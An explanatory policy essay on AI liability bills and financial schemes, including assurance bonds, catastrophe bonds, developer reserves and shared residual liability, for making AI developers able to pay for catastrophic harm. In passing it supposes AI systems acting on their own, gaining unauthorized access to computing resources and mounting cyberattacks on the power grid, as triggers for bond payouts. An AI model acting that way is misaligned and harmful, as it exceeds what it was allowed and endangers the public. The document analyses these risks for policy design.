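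Eastland reports in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (2026) that courts have few precedents for dividing blame between the company that made a model and the business that used it, or for deciding how careful a developer must be. When Congress required insurance for oil spills and reactor accidents, it also settled who was liable.

Several bills would settle who is liable for harm caused by AI. The table includes one model bill, which a campaign group has drafted for state legislatures to adopt.

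| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act (2025) | Make developers liable for defective design and failure to warn |
| Hawley–Murphy bill (October 2026) | Make developers and operators liable, in civil and criminal law, for hacking by AI agents |
| CLAIM Act (draft, October 2026) | Make developers liable to third parties even if they took reasonable care |
| SAFE AI Act (outline, November 2026) | Require safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties |
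| ARCH Act (model bill) | Make developers of the most powerful models strictly liable for catastrophic harm |

The entry for the AI LEAD Act comes from the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*. A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy applies to developers who fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes its penalties. The CLAIM Act, a draft by Representative Lori Trahan, would make it easier for third parties to sue, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

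When the SAFE AI Act's sponsors announced it, the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) mentioned penalties but not liability to victims. By early December there was a discussion draft that would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

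The reports on these federal bills describe who would have to pay, but they don't describe any requirement to prove ability to pay. The fullest text is the Future of Life Institute's model bill, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (ARCH Act). It defines catastrophic harm as at least 100 deaths, at least 500 serious injuries or illnesses, major disruption of critical infrastructure, or more than $1 billion of property damage. Under the bill, a developer could not escape liability for such harm by arguing that the model had acted on its own.

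The bill's first finding is that these harms can be too large for any victim or business customer to "absorb or insure against". Yet the bill does not require the developer to carry insurance or hold any other funds to cover them. If a developer with $1 billion in assets caused $5 billion of damage, the victims would have a clear right to $5 billion but could collect at most $1 billion.

Victims might recover more if several companies had built the model. The Future of Life Institute's bill would make every frontier developer in a model's chain of development liable for the whole loss, so victims could pursue the richest. If a company had modified another developer's model, that developer would often be wealthier, but if the company had trained its own model from scratch, victims would have no other developer to pursue, and the bill exempts passive investors.

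Strict liability without compulsory insurance could also move dangerous work to small firms, as Ringleb and Wiggins's study suggests. The ARCH Act partly addresses this by covering affiliates under the same day-to-day management, but it would not stop an independent start-up from doing the work. The cost of training a frontier model is probably a better barrier, because few companies with little to lose can afford it.

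The ALI Adviser's *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* warns that a general rule of strict liability would substantially raise the cost of compensating people through insurance. That is a reason to prefer Trout's approach, which combines compulsory cover with strict liability for a narrow set of catastrophes and leaves everyday faults to ordinary law.

Democrats plan to introduce many AI bills once they take control of Congress, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026). Weil suggests adding compulsory insurance to the FRONTIER Act, which, as written, would create licensed auditors and federal oversight. The amendment could be short, but it would have to state the amount of insurance required and preferably provide a way to adjust it for inflation. The $150 million maximum for offshore oil facilities has no such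 adjustment.

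## Proposals that AI developers post bonds, hold reserves or share liability

Insurance is one way to ensure that an AI developer can pay for the harm it causes. The developer could also deposit money in advance, have investors provide it or keep its own reserve, and the law could make rival developers pay whatever the developer cannot. The closest general theory comes from environmental economists' work on new chemicals and industrial processes.

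### The assurance bond

Costanza and Perrings (1990), in *A flexible assurance bonding system for improved environmental management*, proposed a bond for activities whose effects nobody can yet predict. A company would pay for known damage as it occurred and deposit a sum equal to the best current estimate of the largest future damage it might cause. A neutral party would hold the deposit in an escrow account, where it would earn interest. If the damage happened, the money would pay for repairs and compensation. The company would get the money back only if it proved that the damage had not happened or would not happen.

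Under this scheme, a company has to prove that it is safe before it regains the use of its money, whereas victims normally have to prove that a company harmed them. This gives the company a reason to pay for research into its own risks, which it might otherwise prefer not to know about.

The scheme needs an agreed worst case, a test for releasing the money and a date when the bond ends. In *The 4P Approach to Dealing with Scientific Uncertainty*, Costanza and Cornwell (1992) proposed that the regulator hold each bond for a fixed period and return parts of it as the evidence improved. A court-like body would settle disputes about refunds, using independent scientific advice.

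Basing a bond on the worst case doesn't require estimating its probability, which makes the idea attractive for AI. But somebody still has to decide how bad the worst case is. Perrings points out in *Environmental Bonds and the Incentive to Research* that an unprecedented activity gives no basis even for listing its possible outcomes, so the only evidence is whatever experiments reveal beforehand. For AI, the ARCH Act's definition of catastrophic harm starts at $1 billion of property damage, while Weil's comparison with COVID-19 reaches $16 trillion. The largest developers could deposit $1 billion, but a $16 trillion bond would amount to a ban because nobody could deposit that much.

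Costanza and Cornwell thought bonds would cost companies little, because a company would lose only the difference between the interest on its deposit and what it could have earned elsewhere. For a fast-growing company, that difference is large. If a developer deposits $20 billion at 4% interest and could have earned 15% by investing the money in computing power, the bond costs the developer $2.2 billion a year.

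They accepted that bonds would favour large businesses, and called this "exactly the desired effect", since a company that cannot afford its risks should not pass them to the public. Small companies could band together or move to safer work. A small AI company might build on someone else's model instead of training its own.

*An experimental analysis of the effectiveness of an environmental assurance bonding system* (Cornwell and Costanza, 1994) was an early test of the idea. It used a computer game in which players ran a simulated company for 60 "years", deciding how much to produce and how much to spend on reducing waste. At first, players paid uncertain penalties after causing damage. Between years 20 and 40, they switched to posting a bond, which was refunded to the extent that they did less damage than estimated. According to the preliminary results, players made more profit for each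 unit of waste under the bond. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, since they had already played at least 20 simulated years. They also didn't have to work out the worst case themselves, because the game supplied it.

After Deepwater Horizon, *The Perfect Spill* (Costanza, Batker and colleagues, 2010) again proposed assurance bonds, because BP's compensation fund was created only after the spill. The accident cost BP about $55 billion, excluding fines and penalties. A bond large enough to cover that for a single well would have equalled nearly a quarter of the company's total assets.

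### Bonds that investors would buy

Few AI developers could set aside that much cash, so two proposals would raise it from investors. Both adapt the catastrophe bond, a security whose investors lose their principal if a defined disaster occurs. Insurers have used these bonds since the 1990s to cover hurricanes and earthquakes.

To issue an "AI risk bond", a developer would first describe a harmful event, such as a model repeatedly giving confident but false answers where accuracy matters, and say how bad it must be before the bond pays. Independent auditors would then rate the developer's safety practices and the event it had chosen. Investors would buy the bond, and their money would go into escrow. If the event happened, the money would go to the victims. Otherwise investors would get it back with a return that reflected the risk.

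The developer defines the event because, supporters argue, no regulator could list every way AI might go wrong, and any list would soon be out of date. They expect investors to demand a higher return if the definition is weak or vague. The bonds are meant for failures of present AI systems, not for human extinction or similar scenarios.

A simple model links the return to the risk. Let p be the chance of a payout, as investors see it. Let r be what a safe asset pays back for each dollar invested, and R what the bond pays back if the event does not happen. Investors dislike risk, so the model values a sum w at 1 − e^(−aw), where a larger a means a stronger dislike. In a competitive market, the bond and the safe asset must be equally attractive:

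1 − e^(−ar) = (1 − p)(1 − e^(−aR))

Suppose a is 1 and the safe asset earns 4%, so that r is 1.04. The bond must then earn 7.8% if the chance of a payout is 2%, and 26.7% if the chance is 10%. If the chance is above about 35%, no return is high enough to attract buyers. A developer can therefore cut its costs by making its AI system safer, or by disclosing more if that persuades investors that very bad outcomes are less likely.

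AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes bonds for larger disasters, such as a cyberattack by an AI system that severely damages the power grid. A separate legal entity would hold the money investors put in, and the developer would pay the investors a yearly coupon. The coupon would include a surcharge based on an independent index of the developer's safety practices.

The bond could pay out after a court awarded damages, which would be accurate but slow. It could pay after a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining unauthorized access to more than a set amount of resources, but the event might not match the actual harm. Or it could pay when AI losses across the whole industry passed a set level. Nobody would then have to prove whose model was to blame, but careful developers would share the cost of careless ones. AI Frontiers suggests combining the first two,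 so that a measurable event moves the money into escrow and a court confirms liability before victims receive it.

AI Frontiers assumes that five developers would each pay about $10 million a year. It estimates that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and would want four to six times that on top for taking the risk, so the coupon would be 10% to 14%. At those rates, the developers' combined $50 million a year would support roughly $350 million to $500 million of cover. AI Frontiers thinks the cover could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years.

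That cover is expensive. At 10% to 14% a year, a developer's coupon payments would add up to the full amount of its cover within seven to ten years. Reactor owners pay about 0.3% a year for liability insurance, and mining companies usually pay 1% to 3% for a bond.

### Reserves held by the developer

Some developers may already be setting money aside. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to settle lawsuits, because insurers would not fully cover AI risks. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* puts OpenAI's insurance for emerging AI risks at about $300 million and its investor funds at roughly $60 billion. The Financial Times's sources disagreed about the insurance figure, according to Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025).

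OpenAI had also discussed setting up a captive insurer, according to a Financial Times report that Reuters relayed but could not immediately verify (Insurance Journal, 2025). Anthropic was reportedly using some of its own money towards a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, though EconoFact says it is unclear how much.

If the $300 million figure is right, OpenAI's insurance would have covered only a fifth of a settlement that size. Investors presumably provided the $60 billion to build and run AI models, and the company can spend it on them, so it is not a reserve. The reports also concern fairly ordinary lawsuits, such as those over copyright, and give no figure for how much either company would set aside.

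A law could require AI developers to hold a reserve, as in Shavell's minimum asset requirement, but nobody appears to have proposed an amount. Trout used a figure of $20 billion to test whether developers could survive a large liability, but did not propose requiring them to hold that amount.

### Making rivals pay the excess

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that when one frontier developer causes a catastrophe and cannot pay for all of it, the others pay the rest. The proposal is based on the state guaranty funds that protect policyholders when an insurer fails. A formula would set each developer's share according to how risky it was, and might include its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI.

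Suppose a developer worth $50 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $200 billion of harm. A precaution that halves the chance is worth $100 million a year to society, but only $25 million a year to the developer, because it cannot lose more than $50 billion. If five rivals were liable for the other $150 billion, the precaution would also save them a combined $75 million a year. The six developers together would then gain as much as society does, so they would have a financial reason to fund any precaution that costs less than the expected harm it prevents.

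Developers would have to cooperate to act on this. Friedman expects them to agree on safety practices and outside audits, and perhaps to set up a mutual insurer, as many of the largest American law firms have done. Like the members of Trout's proposed mutual, they would also have more reason to pay for safety tools that rivals can copy. The law could exempt such agreements from antitrust rules to remove any doubt about their legality.

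Under Friedman's simplest trigger, rivals pay only after the developer at fault has run out of money, which keeps as much of the loss as possible on the company that caused it. But if that company fails, its staff and technology might end up at a less careful company, so Friedman also considers earlier triggers. Under one of these, rivals start paying once damages reach a fixed amount, which the proposal leaves as "$X". The company at fault might then have to repay its rivals over time.

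The table compares the four designs.

| Design | What triggers payment | Who holds the money | Amount | Who pays above that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI risk bond | An event that the developer defines | An escrow account | No figure proposed | The developer, if it can |
| Catastrophe bond | A court award, a measurable event or industry-wide losses | A separate legal entity | $350 million to $500 million at first | The developer, if it can |
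| Developer's reserve | A settlement or court judgment | The developer or its captive | No figure proposed | The developer's other assets |
| Shared residual liability | One developer cannot pay, or damages pass a set level | Nobody until it is due | All of the excess | Nobody, once the other developers run out |

### Who estimates the harm

Mine operators and waste companies that estimated their own cleanup costs tended to underestimate them. An AI risk bond gives the developer a similar opportunity if the developer defines the event that triggers a payout, because it can define that event too narrowly. Investors may not correct this, since they lose money when the bond pays out and will accept a lower return if a payout is unlikely.

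In the example above, a developer could cut the return it pays investors from 26.7% to 7.8%, without making its AI system any safer, by narrowing the definition until the chance of a payout fell from 10% to 2%. The victims would want a broad definition, but they have no part in the sale. Supporters rely on auditors to give weak definitions a poor rating, but investors who read the terms will see that a narrow definition favours them, whereas a vague one leaves them unable to tell when they would lose their money. A regulator could address this by setting a minimum trigger and a minimum sum, but this would bring back the fixed list that supporters wanted to avoid.

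AI Frontiers bases its figures for catastrophe bonds on what developers might be willing to pay, not on an estimate of the harm. Friedman puts the damage from Hurricane Katrina at about $125 billion. In a disaster of that size, $500 million would cover 0.4% of the damage, and even $5 billion would cover 4%.

The safety surcharge would also be a fairly weak incentive. On $100 million of cover, the difference between a 14% and a 10% coupon is $4 million a year. AI Frontiers says frontier developers already spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on safety research and compliance.

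Shared liability avoids the problem of estimating the harm beforehand, because developers pay after a court has measured it. But it still requires a formula for dividing the damages among them. If the formula used computing power, model size or revenue, two developers of the same size would owe the same amount even if one took far more precautions. (Trout made a similar complaint about the fees for indemnifying reactors.) Regulators could add safety test results to the formula if they trusted the results.

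Friedman also acknowledges that the scheme depends on the underlying liability law. If courts rarely hold the first developer liable, its rivals have little to fear.

### Whether the money would still be there

Money in escrow or in a separate legal entity should survive the developer's bankruptcy, which is the main strength of both kinds of investor bond. Taylor Energy did not go bankrupt, but its trust still held $432 million long after the company had sold the rest of its business. A developer's own reserve offers much less protection, because the developer can spend it before an accident and other creditors can claim it afterwards. Unless a trustee holds it, the reserve is in effect a self-bond. A captive insurer controlled by its parent is only slightly better.

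This security ties up a dollar in escrow for every dollar of cover, whereas an insurer can use the same capital to back many separate risks, since they are unlikely to go wrong together. Catastrophe bonds also usually last only three to five years. A developer whose bond expired soon after an AI accident might have trouble selling another, even if the accident was at a different company. Mining companies had a similar problem in 2002, when sureties withdrew after losses elsewhere.

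According to AI Frontiers, a disaster serious enough to trigger a bond would cause AI companies' share prices to fall sharply. That risk might deter some investors, though others could protect themselves by betting against technology shares. The fall would not affect victims' compensation, because the money would already be in escrow.

Shared liability is much more exposed to a downturn across the whole industry. In the earlier example, the five rivals owed $150 billion, or $30 billion each. If each was worth $50 billion and could turn all of it into cash, they could pay. If the disaster halved their value to $25 billion each, all five would go bankrupt and the victims would still be owed $25 billion. Governments might also order similar AI models offline, much as Japan shut down its reactors after Fukushima, which would cut off the rivals' income just when they had to pay.

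Insurers have a related fear. Kevin Kalinich, head of cyber risk at the insurance broker Aon, said insurers cannot afford an AI provider's mistake that turns into "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk", according to Asianet Newsable.

The scheme would be safer with members such as Alphabet and Microsoft, which have large businesses besides AI. But those companies would pay most of the damages owed by a reckless start-up, so they would have good reason to oppose the law, or to watch start-ups closely if it passed. A yearly limit on payments, like the one for reactor owners, would reduce the danger of one bankruptcy causing others, but victims would wait longer to be paid.

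### When the developer gets its money back

A mining company gets its bond back after it has reshaped the land and the plants have grown. There is no similar moment for an AI model. A developer that keeps the model on its own computers can at least switch it off, which would end most of the risk unless somebody had already stolen a copy. If the developer publishes the model's weights, anyone can keep a copy, and the developer cannot recall those copies.

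The Future of Life Institute's ARCH Act deals with this by setting a time limit. A developer that releases a model's weights is strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm that the model, or any model based on it, causes within five years of the release. The limit makes a bond or an insurance policy much easier to price. But the model may be just as dangerous after the limit, and could become more so as people modify it and connect it to better tools. Defences may also have improved by then, though, and criminals may prefer newer models.

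A strict version of Costanza and Perrings's refund test might never return the money. Safety tests can show that a model can do something dangerous, but it is much harder to show that nobody will ever find a way to make it do so. A more workable bond would return part of the money after pre-release tests, more after a year or two of use, and the rest on a fixed date. An industry fund could then take over the remaining risk, as West Virginia's bond pool does for abandoned coal mines, though ideally with more money than that pool has.

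The period matters a great deal to companies that give their models away. At the same interest rates as before, a $1 billion bond would cost $110 million a year, or $550 million over five years. A free model may bring in little revenue to pay for that. A bond would therefore favour models that developers don't give away. Some supporters might welcome that, but it should be a deliberate choice.

If an investor bond lasts three years and the harm appears in the fourth, the investors will already have their money back. Claims-made insurance leaves the same gap when pollution damage emerges slowly.

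### What a smaller bond could still do

Defenders of bonds can reply that a bond needs to be large enough to change behavior, even if it wouldn't cover the worst case. Cornwell and Costanza describe the deposit on a glass bottle as the simplest example of their idea. The deposit may not cover the cost of the most harmful way to throw a bottle away, but it is large enough to make people bring the bottle back.

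For AI, this suggests a bond that secures a particular duty, such as protecting a model's weights from theft or reporting serious incidents. None of the four designs is a bond of this kind. Suppose good security costs $100 million and a developer would forfeit a $1 billion bond if inspectors found that it had skipped the work. The developer has a financial reason to do the work as long as the chance of getting caught is above 10%. If it would lose the same bond only after a catastrophe with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year, halving that chance would save it $500,000 a year on average. Shogren and colleagues' work also supports this approach, since bonds suit duties that an inspector can check.

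A modest fund could also pay the victims of smaller accidents quickly. The $500 million suggested as possible in AI Frontiers would have covered the Lac-Mégantic settlement. But a bond that pays only for extreme disasters would not help these victims, and a lower trigger would make payouts more likely and the bond more expensive. AI risk bonds are better suited to this purpose, provided that developers don't define the event that triggers payment too narrowly.

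To sell bonds, developers would also have to publish more about their risks and let in outside auditors, and the bonds' price would reflect how investors judged those risks. AI Frontiers argues that even a failure to sell the bonds would be informative, because it would suggest that the risk was higher than developers or regulators had assumed.

It might also just mean that investors were nervous about anything new, or had lost money elsewhere. The difference between two developers' prices would be a better guide, because a general shortage of capital would affect both. That comparison only works if the bonds have the same trigger, so it would not work for AI risk bonds if each developer wrote its own trigger.
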